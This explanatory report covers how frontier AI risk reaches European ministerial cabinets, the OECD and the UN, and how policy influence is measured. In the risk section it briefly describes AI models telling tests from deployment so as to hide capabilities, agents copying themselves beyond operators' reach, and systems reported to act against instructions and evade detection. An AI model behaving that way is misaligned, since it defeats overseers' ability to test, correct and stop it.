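# How frontier AI risk reaches governments through European ministerial cabinets, the OECD and the UN

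## Frontier AI risk and the public bodies that respond to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. The models that qualify change with each new generation. Diplomats took up the term in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and issued a declaration on the particular safety risks of frontier AI.

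Governments now learn of those risks partly through institutions that were not designed for the purpose. These include the personal offices of European ministers and commissioners, the committees of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the forums of the United Nations, where almost every state has a seat. The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries that produces statistics, analysis and policy standards.

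### What frontier AI is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that the Bletchley governments asked for, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition covers a program that drafts contracts, writes software and answers chemistry questions, but not one that only reads X-rays. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window or the tools that let it browse the web and run code. Developers call a system an agent when it can act in the world with limited human oversight.

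Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They feed text, images and other data into a very large network of simple units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the outputs improve. Further training refines the result. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. This cost largely explains why so few organisations do it.

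This way of building models matters to regulators because even the developer cannot know what a finished model will do without testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risk it will pose in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability may stay hidden until after release.

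In the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of widespread AI use across society, such as job losses. The AI Act's meaning applies from here on.

### The risks that officials discuss

On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that review, briefed the UN Security Council. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the major threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

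Misuse means people using AI to do deliberate harm. For example, a criminal group might have a model search a hospital's software for flaws and write the code to exploit them. The evidence for this kind of cyber misuse is fairly solid. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same tools, though, and nobody yet knows which side gains more.

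Biological risk is harder to judge. The worry is that a chatbot could give someone with no laboratory training the step-by-step help that once required a specialist. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, though the tests did not prove that the models could provide such help. It also remains unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hinder such a person.

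Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an agent might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot reach and continue its task after they have tried to stop it. Concern about this risk is no longer confined to specialists. According to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen listed the possibility of the technology escaping control among the risks that EU leaders would discuss at their meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026.

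In a severe form of concentration of power, a small group inside a government could use AI systems to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation it now needs. In a milder form, a country's banks and ministries all run on one foreign company's model, so the country cannot easily refuse when the company changes its terms. EU leaders in Dublin discussed the commercial version, concentration of market power, alongside cybersecurity, children's rights and election integrity, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). So a minister who talks about "AI risk" may well mean something other than frontier AI.

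The evidence for the risks on this list is uneven, as proponents of the case admit. Some risks have documented harms, but for others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may act too late. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, made much the same point in the preliminary report that the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two documents are not fully independent.

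People also disagree openly about tone. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts openly shared AI models, told the same Security Council meeting that science-fiction imagery and fear should not drive decisions. He was most concerned about "asymmetry", in which attackers have powerful AI but defenders do not, or only a few companies and countries have it.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

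In July 2026, Delangue's company suffered a cyberattack that involved an autonomous AI agent. He told the meeting that the attack showed the need for greater transparency and stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing AI incidents, and he suggested that companies should have to share the full traces of what their agents do. According to Xinhua, Bengio added that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic, also spoke. Altman asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents that matter to global security.

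Bengio's warning casts some doubt on what he and colleagues wrote in February, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control. But the behaviour he described in September does not refute that judgement, because the review's definition of loss of control requires that there be no clear way to regain it. A system can disobey an instruction or hide what it is doing while its operators can still shut it down.

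### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and this is typical. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said in July 2026 that frontier developers "are basically concentrated in two countries", meaning the United States and China, in an interview carried by Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). A rough count bears him out. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues give as examples, eight come from American or Chinese developers. The others come from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland, which leaves the EU with one, from the French company Mistral. (The list is illustrative and does not rank the systems, so the true frontier is if anything narrower.)

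European governments are trying to change this. Several have agreed to set up a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, with over €1 billion in initial funding and a start planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. An EU envoy said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). For now, most governments that discuss frontier AI are discussing products made by companies in other countries, and how much leverage they have over those companies is a separate question.

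### The three settings compared

| Setting | Members | Who speaks for a government | How it decides | Main kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ministers and their offices, within the EU | 27 states | Ministers in the Council of the EU; presidents and prime ministers in the European Council | The Council usually by qualified majority, and on most laws jointly with the European Parliament; the European Council normally by consensus | EU regulation: binding |
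| OECD | 38 states; the EU also takes part | Ambassadors in the OECD Council; officials in its committees | Normally by consensus | OECD recommendation: not legally binding |
| United Nations | 193 states | Ambassadors, with ministers or leaders at high-level meetings | General Assembly: one vote per state, though it adopts many texts by consensus; Security Council: at least nine of 15 votes, with a veto for each of five permanent members on matters of substance | General Assembly resolution: generally not binding on states; Security Council decisions can bind |

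A qualified majority in the Council of the EU normally means 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, so no single country can block most EU laws. The OECD instead decides by consensus. A text passes when no member objects, which gives each member considerable influence over the wording.

The OECD's *Members and partners* page lists 38 member countries, up from 20 founders in 1960, and eight more are in accession talks. Romania is the closest to joining. Mediafax's *Premierul Luca Niculescu va merge luni la Paris* reports that it had secured 24 of the 25 formal opinions it needed by November 2026, but the existing members must still approve its entry unanimously. The OECD's secretary-general expected the process to finish by the end of the year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cel mai important proiect al României după aderarea la NATO și UE* (2026). The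 European Commission also sits in on the OECD's work but, according to an older OECD page, has no vote.

Twenty-two EU states belong to the OECD and all 27 belong to the UN, so one government may speak on frontier AI in every body in the table, often through a different ministry each time. The United States and China, the two powers with frontier AI developers, belong to fewer of these bodies. The United States is a member of the OECD and the UN but not the EU. China is only a "Key Partner" of the OECD, a status that lets it join policy discussions without being a member. The UN is the only one of these bodies with both countries as full members, and both hold a veto in its Security Council.

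### Binding and non-binding texts

A binding instrument creates legal duties. The clearest example is an EU regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. After a ministers' meeting on 1 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that under the Act a provider may not continue developing, selling or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. The Act still depends on enforcement, and Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that she said the Commission intends to make full use of its enforcement powers.

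A non-binding instrument, which lawyers often call soft law, records what governments have agreed to aim for. Examples include OECD recommendations and most UN General Assembly resolutions. A state that ignores one may get awkward questions from other states, but it will not be taken to court for it.

The EU also produces many non-binding texts. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announces that on 19 November 2026 EU ministers approved "conclusions" on the skills citizens need to deal with AI. Conclusions state a shared position and do not oblige companies to do anything. A reader who sees a headline that "the EU has agreed" on something in AI therefore learns little without knowing what kind of text was agreed.

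In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### The EU institutions, and the word "cabinet"

The EU's institutions have names that seem almost chosen to confuse. The European Commission is the executive. It has one commissioner from each member state, it proposes nearly all EU laws, and it enforces parts of them itself, including the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The Council of the EU consists of national ministers, who negotiate the Commission's proposals and, in most fields, adopt them jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. Its membership varies with the subject, so telecom ministers come for digital files and finance ministers for budgets.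 The European Council is a different body. It brings together the presidents and prime ministers, sets political direction and passes no laws. (The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, is not part of the EU at all.)

In late 2026, the European Council discussed AI while ministers in the Council of the EU worked on draft laws. The European Council's members held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. They agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, and von der Leyen promised a Commission proposal on financing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. On 1 December, the telecom ministers settled a common position on a satellite regulation and discussed a proposed law on cloud computing and AI development. The same Council formation had dealt with the AI Act earlier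 in the year. In June, the minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, listed a May agreement on the Act among the presidency's results, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026*.

Each of these ministers and commissioners has a cabinet, meaning their own office of politically appointed advisers. This sense of the word comes from French and Belgian practice. In London or Washington, the cabinet is the group of senior ministers or secretaries who run the government. A ministerial cabinet is separate from the permanent administration, the career civil servants who stay when the minister leaves. Every European commissioner's office, called a Commission cabinet, follows the same model. A record that a company or researcher "met the cabinet" therefore means that they met advisers,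 possibly without the minister.

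## What policy influence means and how it is measured

Policy influence is a difference in a decision that would not have occurred without the actor's effort. Access means getting a hearing from those who decide, whether or not it changes anything, and a logged meeting with a minister's advisers is evidence of it. Agenda-setting means getting a public body to take up an issue, or one description of it, for discussion or decision. In practice, actors quite often achieve one of these without another, so evidence of access alone does not show that an actor affected a decision.

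US rulemaking shows that an agency can consider and cite an adviser's comments without changing the rule. Federal agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text (reported in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court.

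An issue can also reach the top of the agenda without leading to a new policy. In 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits within the limit, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill's supporters had brought the issue to the top of the agenda but did not achieve adoption, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines as the selection and formal approval of one idea from among its competitors. *The Challenges of Climate Change Policy* analyses the bill's failure using the theory of agendas described below.

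Other actors get what they want but would have got it anyway. The political scientists Schneider and Baltz compared what interest groups in four countries wanted from 15 European Commission legislative proposals with the lead ministry's initial position. Dür (2008) reports in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that on many of the issues no group contested the ministry's position. A group that agreed with the ministry got its way, and apparently would have done so without lobbying. But Dür cautions that a ministry may have taken the groups' wishes into account before anyone began measuring.

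### How issues reach an agenda, and how they stay off it

The best-known account of agendas is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it as three separate streams of activity. The problem stream consists of issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists inside and outside government develop, often before anybody has asked for them. The political stream includes elections and the national mood.

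A "policy window" is an occasional moment when politicians have a reason to act and someone can join a problem to a proposal. Kingdon called the people who put time and money into making that connection policy entrepreneurs. A disaster can open a window, and so can a bad set of statistics. Most windows close before anyone has used them, so having a proposal ready helps a great deal. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* points out that how people label the problem also matters.

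The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like an event of this kind. That September, company heads brought their ideas for incident reporting to the UN Security Council, which then had both a problem and a set of proposals before it. This does not show that governments will adopt any of the proposals.

Kingdon's framework is easy to apply loosely. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the main texts, but only 334 that set out to apply the framework. They also quote an earlier review's criticism that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. It is also easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed.

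In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that an actor can exercise power openly, by winning a decision, or quietly, by sustaining the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues.

Bachrach and Baratz mainly criticized Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, *Who Governs?* (1961). As a rough test of influence, Dahl counted how often a person successfully initiated an important policy over opposition, vetoed someone else's, or initiated one that nobody opposed. A citizens' commission that advised the mayor had neither initiated nor vetoed any of his proposals, and Dahl considered it virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would fit equally well with a commission so powerful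 that the mayor "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with."

Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like. Congress passes every one, but this perfect record is not evidence that he has power over Congress.

The obvious objection to nondecisions is that nobody can observe them. Bachrach and Baratz partly concede this when they write that the most successful ones cannot be identified with decisions on specific issues. Dahl insisted on concrete cases of key decisions, which is too strict if he meant that only recorded votes count. But a claim that somebody kept frontier AI off an agenda does need some evidence, such as a deleted item or a mandate that one delegation insisted on narrowing. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is usually that officials were busy with other work.

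### Expert communities

When a subject is new and technical, ministers may not know what they want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise in world politics, argued that this uncertainty gives experts their opportunity. An "epistemic community", in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
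- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

Such a network can tell a government what its interests are, or describe the problem in a way that leads the government to work them out. Haas expected the effect to be larger when officials are regulating something for the first time and have no strong views about it. These conditions fit frontier AI fairly well.

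AI researchers as a whole do not meet this definition, because they disagree about how likely a loss of control is and what would cause it. A narrower group, such as the scientists who write international reviews of AI risk, might meet it. But someone would have to show that the group's members share beliefs, not just that the same names recur from one panel to the next.

Haas also acknowledged limits to expert influence. Ikenberry, a contributor to the same journal issue, studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, and concluded that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas also reviewed earlier research on contacts between officials of different governments. Those researchers had mapped the channels well but could not show that what passed through them had an independent effect on outcomes,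 and the links weakened as issues became more politically prominent. These findings are a reason for caution about crediting expert networks with frontier AI policy in late 2026, when presidents and prime ministers have taken up the subject themselves.

To meet Haas's demanding standard of proof, a researcher has to identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, and find credible alternative outcomes that their influence ruled out. They should also compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and look at the periods before and after. Few researchers have done all this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and examined single cases, which cannot supply the comparison Haas wanted.

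### Choosing the forum

Actors can also try to influence where a decision is made, which political scientists call forum shopping or venue shopping. Dür discusses Michalowitz's case study of the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, an industry body that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, and the group succeeded in moving decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. Michalowitz still judged the group not particularly influential because it influenced only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential.

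Dür's argument is stronger on the choice of forum, because the forum determines who votes and whether the result is binding. One government can block an OECD recommendation, which is not binding, but usually cannot block an EU regulation. A company that wants no binding rules on its models therefore has a reason to publicly support international principles. An official who believes that a cross-border problem needs a cross-border answer also has a reason to support them, so motive cannot be inferred from that support alone.

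### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür describes influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. To measure it, researchers try to work out what would have happened otherwise, using three main methods.

Process tracing establishes what a group wanted, whom it met, how the officials responded and whether the result reflects the group's wishes. Cowles (1995) used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company leaders, helped to bring about the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that relaunched European integration. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. One would expect the same evidence if governments had already wanted much the same thing, so the method's reliability depends on how thoroughly the researcher looks for rival explanations.

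The method's main weakness is that evidence of a key step may be missing. If the decisive conversation took place in private, the researcher may wrongly treat the lack of evidence as proof that there was no influence. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their role, officials have reasons to deny that anyone swayed them, and both forget. The work is also slow, so these studies cover few cases, probably the more contentious ones.

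A survey can ask groups to rate their own influence or that of others, or it can ask outside observers. This is comparatively simple, and the answers can in principle cover every channel of influence, including private ones. But it measures reputation. In EU trade policy, Dür and a colleague found that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that they had little influence and the other side had a lot. An association may overstate its influence to impress its members, while a powerful lobby may understate its own to avoid provoking an opposing lobby. Outside experts may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

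**Comparing demands with results.** Political scientists call this preference attainment. Schneider and Baltz used a version that allows for the starting point. Put the possible policies on a scale, and let G be the group's ideal, M the lead ministry's initial position and F the country's final position. Then:

influence = |G − M| − |G − F|

If the group wants 9, the ministry starts at 4 and the country ends at 6, the distance shrinks from 5 to 3, so the group scores 2. If the ministry starts at 9 and stays there, the group scores 0, even though it got everything it wanted.

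This measure captures secret lobbying as long as the lobbying changes the result, and can be applied to many decisions at once. A US project that studied 98 issues on which lobbyists had recently worked found that a group's money only weakly predicted its success and that business did only slightly better than other actors.

The method's main defect is that it can count coincidence as influence. In the example above, the country may have moved from 4 to 6 because of an election. The method can also miss real influence. If pressure from a rival lobby would have moved the ministry from 4 to 1, and the group kept it at 4, the formula gives the group 0 even though this may have been its most effective work.

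Another problem is that groups often ask for more than they expect to get. A simple count of demands met also gives every demand equal weight. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20% of its issues may have won on every issue it cared about.

Dür judges that tracing tends to underestimate influence and that comparing demands with results tends to overestimate it, so he recommends combining methods. Ghodsy (2025), in a master's thesis, combined all three methods to study the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on media pluralism. When the methods disagree, it is still hard to decide what to believe.

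### An invented example: ten demands

Suppose a group sends lawmakers ten demands on a draft AI law, and the final law meets seven of them. In its annual report, the group claims a success rate of 70%.

However, four of the seven provisions the group claimed credit for were already in the draft that the majority supported before the group wrote its letter, so it can be credited with at most three. Suppose a large member state had separately asked for two of those three and had the votes to insist on them. Only the group requested the remaining provision, and someone would still have to check whether officials had thought of it themselves. The group's influence therefore accounts for between zero and three provisions.

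The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success differ depending on whether they consider a "reversion point", the situation that would prevail if no new decision passed. The final text might look like seven gains for the group when compared with having no law at all, but it contains three when compared with the majority's draft.

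The ceiling of three also assumes that the group's work began with the letter. If the group had persuaded the drafters to include one of the original four provisions a year earlier, or had defeated a rival's attempt to delete one, three would be too low. An earlier draft without the provision, or the text of the rival's amendment, would support such a claim. The stage at which a study starts counting therefore matters a lot, particularly in the EU. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* distinguishes six stages, from the emergence of a problem to the evaluation of the policy, and argues that lobbies' influence fluctuates between them.

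### What recent studies of AI policy measure

Researchers have got further in measuring what people tell AI regulators than in measuring what the regulators do about it. Tran and colleagues collected the responses to 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI, issued by ten agencies. They set aside short comments, mass-campaign duplicates and files without usable text, which reduced 13,698 submissions to 2,664. A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. (Checked against text that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form.)

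For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can use public comments alone to dominate regulators through sheer technical information, one route to what critics call capture.

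This finding concerns supply and does not establish influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on US rulemaking in general, which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. If both findings hold for AI, businesses probably influence rules by means other than citations.

European figures on the AI Act mostly measure access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted meetings about the Act in 2023. It found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings with members of the European Parliament and 86% of those with high-level Commission officials. An imbalance this large probably made some difference, but a count of meetings cannot show which clauses changed as a result.

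*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) deals with an earlier step, finding out what each group wants. It uses 857 submissions to the Commission's consultations on AI regulation between February 2020 and April 2021. Of these, 348 contain both free text and survey answers that rate concerns about safety and rights, and the importance of explainability, from 0 to 5. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's scores for the text with the same respondents' own ratings. A model that gives the same score every time may still be measuring the wrong thing. Business associations may also amplify their concerns in public when they are unsure that private channels will work, a problem that a better model would not solve.

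*DOCKET* (2026) comes closest to measuring results, though it covers US rulemaking in general rather than AI policy. It uses a language model to compare claims in public comments with provisions that the agency changed or added, and to label each pair "directly taken up", "responsive", "topic only" or "opposed". The study concludes that comments have impact. However, a match shows only preference attainment and has the same weakness as the ten-demands example, because the agency may have already planned the change or heard the same request from twenty others. Stronger evidence of influence would require dated drafts and known positions on a single contested clause. The 2023 dispute over foundation models in the AI Act comes closer to providing these.

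## Ministerial cabinets and their advisers

The Secrétariat général du Gouvernement (2025), an office of about 100 officials that organises the French government's meetings and paperwork, defines a ministerial cabinet as the team that a minister freely chooses and trusts on both technical and political questions. Its members advise the minister and also represent him or her, so they can attend meetings in the minister's place and state the ministry's position. This makes advisers worth persuading in their own right.

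The permanent administration, by contrast, is a hierarchy of departments, each of which prepares and carries out policy in one field. A civil servant there might follow the AI Act under three ministers and write notes for the cabinet's advisers.

French ministers pick their advisers without a competition. According to a government answer to an MP published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, ministers must sign an order that names each cabinet member and defines their job, and nobody may work in a cabinet without being named in the order. A researcher can therefore usually find out who a minister's digital adviser was on a given day.

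A parliamentary office works for a single member of parliament. Its staff can draft amendments and questions on AI but cannot instruct a ministry. A special envoy has a mandate from a president or minister to work on one subject, often abroad. Anne Bouverot, for example, was President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. An envoy may spend more time on AI than any adviser and has a good chance of shaping a summit's agenda. But ministry files do not normally pass through an envoy's office before a decision, so meeting an envoy gives a different kind of access from meeting a cabinet.

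### How big French cabinets are

The French government attaches a count of cabinet staff to each year's budget bill. The 2026 edition of *Personnels affectés dans les cabinets ministériels* lists 521 cabinet members on 1 July 2025, and 2,220 support staff such as drivers, cooks, secretaries and security officers. The prime minister had 75 cabinet members. A full minister may have up to 15, and a minister delegate, who works under a full minister, may normally have up to ten.

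An AI file could concern any of these cabinets:

| Cabinet on 1 July 2025 | Members | Support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 75 | 419 |
| Economy, finance and digital sovereignty | 15 | 43 |
| AI and digital affairs (minister delegate) | 10 | 30 |
| Higher education and research | 15 | 35 |
| Culture | 15 | 72 |
| Interior | 15 | 230 |
| Justice | 16 | 148 |
| Armed forces | 12 | 187 |
| Foreign affairs | 15 | 117 |
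| Europe | 9 | 25 |

The annex does not sort advisers by subject, so it does not show how many cover AI. The minister delegate for AI had a cabinet of ten people, who also had to deal with every other digital question. The cabinet had €248,173 a year for special staff allowances, the second-smallest sum of the 36 cabinets. This may be a sign of low rank, or it may mean that the minister had hired many contract staff, who do not always receive the allowance.

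French cabinets have a reputation as a stage in the careers of senior civil servants, which the annex only partly supports. Of the 521 members, 246 came from the public service and 275 were "on contract", the annex's category for people who were not already public officials.

In 2017 the legal limits were ten cabinet members for a minister, eight for a minister delegate and five for a secretary of state. By 2022 they had risen to 15, 13 and eight, according to the August 2023 edition of the budget annex, and a 2024 decree cut the limit for ministers delegate to ten. There are exceptions to these limits. A decree of April 2026 allowed the minister for public accounts up to 19 members (the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2026-283 du 15 avril 2026* (2026)), and the annex lists the justice and labour cabinets with 16 members each.

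In *Effectifs et coût salarial des cabinets ministériels*, the member of parliament Valentin complained that every new government announces fewer advisers and that the figures contradict these announcements every year. Another member, Pirès Beaune (2026), asked the prime minister in July for a list of the exemptions and the reasons for them in *Transparence relative aux cabinets ministériels*, because the public can hardly find out how many there are.

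### An AI file in Paris, step by step

Suppose that the Council of the EU is negotiating a rule that would make developers of the most capable models report serious incidents within three days. The rule and the quarrel over it are invented, but the procedure is the real one. (France's 2023 position on foundation models, which a later section covers, is the best-known actual case.)

The file starts in the administration. A civil servant in the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which handles digital industry, writes a note of a few pages. She recommends that France support the rule but ask for a longer deadline.

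The digital adviser in the AI minister's cabinet reads the note and reduces it to what the minister has to decide. The adviser can accept the recommendation or send it back, and can add that a company told him last week that the rule is unworkable, or that a researcher told him three days is already too long. An outside briefing probably has its best chance of influencing the ministry's position at this stage, before it is settled. This step is also the hardest to document, because the formal procedures begin only when other ministries have an interest in the file.

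In this case, the interior ministry wants the reports to go to its own cybercrime investigators, and the armed forces ministry wants an exemption for the models it buys. Under the rules set out by the Secrétariat général du Gouvernement, the government may not take an important decision until the ministers concerned have deliberated on it. The lead minister can collect the others' agreement by letter or email, but this is slow because a change made for one ministry has to go back to all the rest.

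Because the file is European, it passes to the Secrétariat général des affaires européennes (SGAE), which works under the prime minister's authority. Under the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2005-1283 du 17 octobre 2005* (2005), the SGAE prepares the positions that France will express in the EU institutions and the OECD, coordinates the ministries for this purpose, and sends the government's instructions to the officials who speak for France there. An SGAE job notice describes the desk work as building negotiating strategies and preparing instructions with the ministries concerned.

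The office originated in a dispute between the foreign and finance ministries after the Second World War. Both claimed the lead on the OECD's predecessor, the foreign ministry because the work was diplomatic and the finance ministry because it was economic. *Définir la position de la France* traces the SGAE back to the secretariat of the committee that had to arbitrate between them. Ministries have a similar rivalry over AI, which one can describe as an industry and another as a security threat.

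If the SGAE cannot get the ministries to agree, it asks the prime minister or his cabinet to decide. Philippe Léglise-Costa, who then headed the office, told MPs so in a closed hearing (the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu no 6* (2017)). The head of the SGAE also has a role in that cabinet, since the job notice gives the post's full title as secretary general and Europe adviser to the prime minister.

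### Arbitration at Matignon

Such disputes are usually settled at an interministerial meeting at Matignon, the prime minister's office, chaired by a member of the prime minister's cabinet. According to the textbook *Droit gouvernemental*, they include difficulties in agreeing on a common position to defend at European or international level. The ministries' representatives put their cases, and in most meetings the chair then decides. Otherwise, the chair may postpone the matter to another meeting or refer it to the prime minister.

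A 2019 circular from the prime minister required ministries that bring a disagreement to the chair to show that they had first tried to resolve it, identify the points still in dispute and propose solutions that take every ministry's position into account, according to a press report circulated by the trade union CFDT-UFETAM (2019). Whoever lists the disputed points has some control over what the chair will rule on. If the economy ministry's list includes "deadline for reports" but not "who receives them", the interior ministry has to push to get the second question considered.

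The Secrétariat général du Gouvernement reproduces a real summons as an example. It called a meeting for 24 May 2024 to decide one point, the financing of a police station renovation in Paris. It went to 11 members of the government and an interministerial delegate, with copies to more than 60 other people. Each member of the government could send at most two representatives, and two of the prime minister's advisers presided. A rule on frontier AI is unlikely to involve fewer ministries.

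A lawyer from the Secrétariat général du Gouvernement attends the meeting and records the decisions. Once the prime minister's cabinet approves the record, the Secrétariat issues it as a *bleu*, named after its blue paper. The decisions in a *bleu* are binding on every ministry.

Three senior people at the Élysée, the president's office, receive a copy of each summons, so the president's staff can follow all this. The president can also call selected ministers to a smaller council. The constitution gives him his own powers in defence and foreign affairs, and his role in other matters grows when he and the government are on the same political side. He has a further reason to be involved in AI because he represents France in the European Council. Léglise-Costa told the MPs that the SGAE contributes to the president's file for the European Council's meetings.

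The SGAE then sends the instructions to France's Permanent Representation in Brussels, in effect its embassy to the EU. The diplomats there negotiate with the other 26 governments, and have to send the file back to Paris if those governments move the text beyond what the instructions allow. Doutriaux (2020), in *L'administration française et l'UE*, describes the EU specialists among French diplomats as a sort of aristocracy within the service, and notes that the head of the Representation has always been a career diplomat, unlike in some other member states.

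French officials who speak about AI at the OECD also get their instructions through the SGAE. The 2005 decree does not mention the United Nations, where France's mission takes its instructions from the foreign ministry. An outside group that has persuaded the SGAE has therefore reached the people who prepare France's position in two of the three settings in this report, but would have to make its case separately to the foreign ministry for the UN.

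A dispute can also continue after Matignon has ruled. When the decision takes the form of a bill, the minister who defends it in parliament may be tempted to let MPs reopen points he lost. The Secrétariat général du Gouvernement therefore watches the debates and warns the prime minister's cabinet about amendments that contradict the ruling.

### Belgium, Germany and Sweden

Belgium is the other country where cabinets are strong, mainly because of coalition politics. Several parties share the government, and each wants its own people to check what the others' ministers are doing. Advisers from the different cabinets negotiate in inter-cabinet working groups. They refer anything they cannot settle to the *kern*, the inner group of the prime minister and deputy prime ministers. A federal reform in the early 2000s formally replaced cabinets with "policy cells", but Belgians still call them cabinets,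 and advisers still do much of the policy work that civil servants do elsewhere.

A German minister has a leadership staff that typically runs the private office, press work, speeches and relations with parliament. Unlike a French cabinet, it does not stand between the minister and the ministry. Officials send notes up the hierarchy to a state secretary, the ministry's top official. State secretaries and heads of directorates are civil servants, but a minister can have them sent into temporary retirement at any time. This gives the minister political control without a separate team of advisers. The Chancellery has "mirror units" that each follow a ministry's work.

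Germany has no close equivalent of the French ruling at Matignon. The constitution lets the chancellor set the broad lines of policy, but each minister runs their own department, and the full cabinet of ministers decides disputes between them. When coalition partners cannot agree on an EU file, Germany often abstains in the Council, which diplomats in Brussels call "the German vote". Under qualified-majority voting, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A lobbyist who wants Germany to withhold support from a text may therefore need to convince only one ministry, whereas in Paris they would have to convince whoever chairs the meeting, or rely on a ministry that can.

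Sweden has still fewer political staff. Of the several thousand people who work in its government offices, roughly 200 are political appointees, including ministers and their state secretaries. The government makes decisions collectively, and officials in one ministry have to prepare a matter jointly with every other ministry it concerns. The government also consults the parliament's committee on EU affairs before ministers go to the Council. Someone trying to influence the Swedish position on AI would probably do better to talk to the civil servants who draft it and to members of that committee than to look for the minister's adviser.

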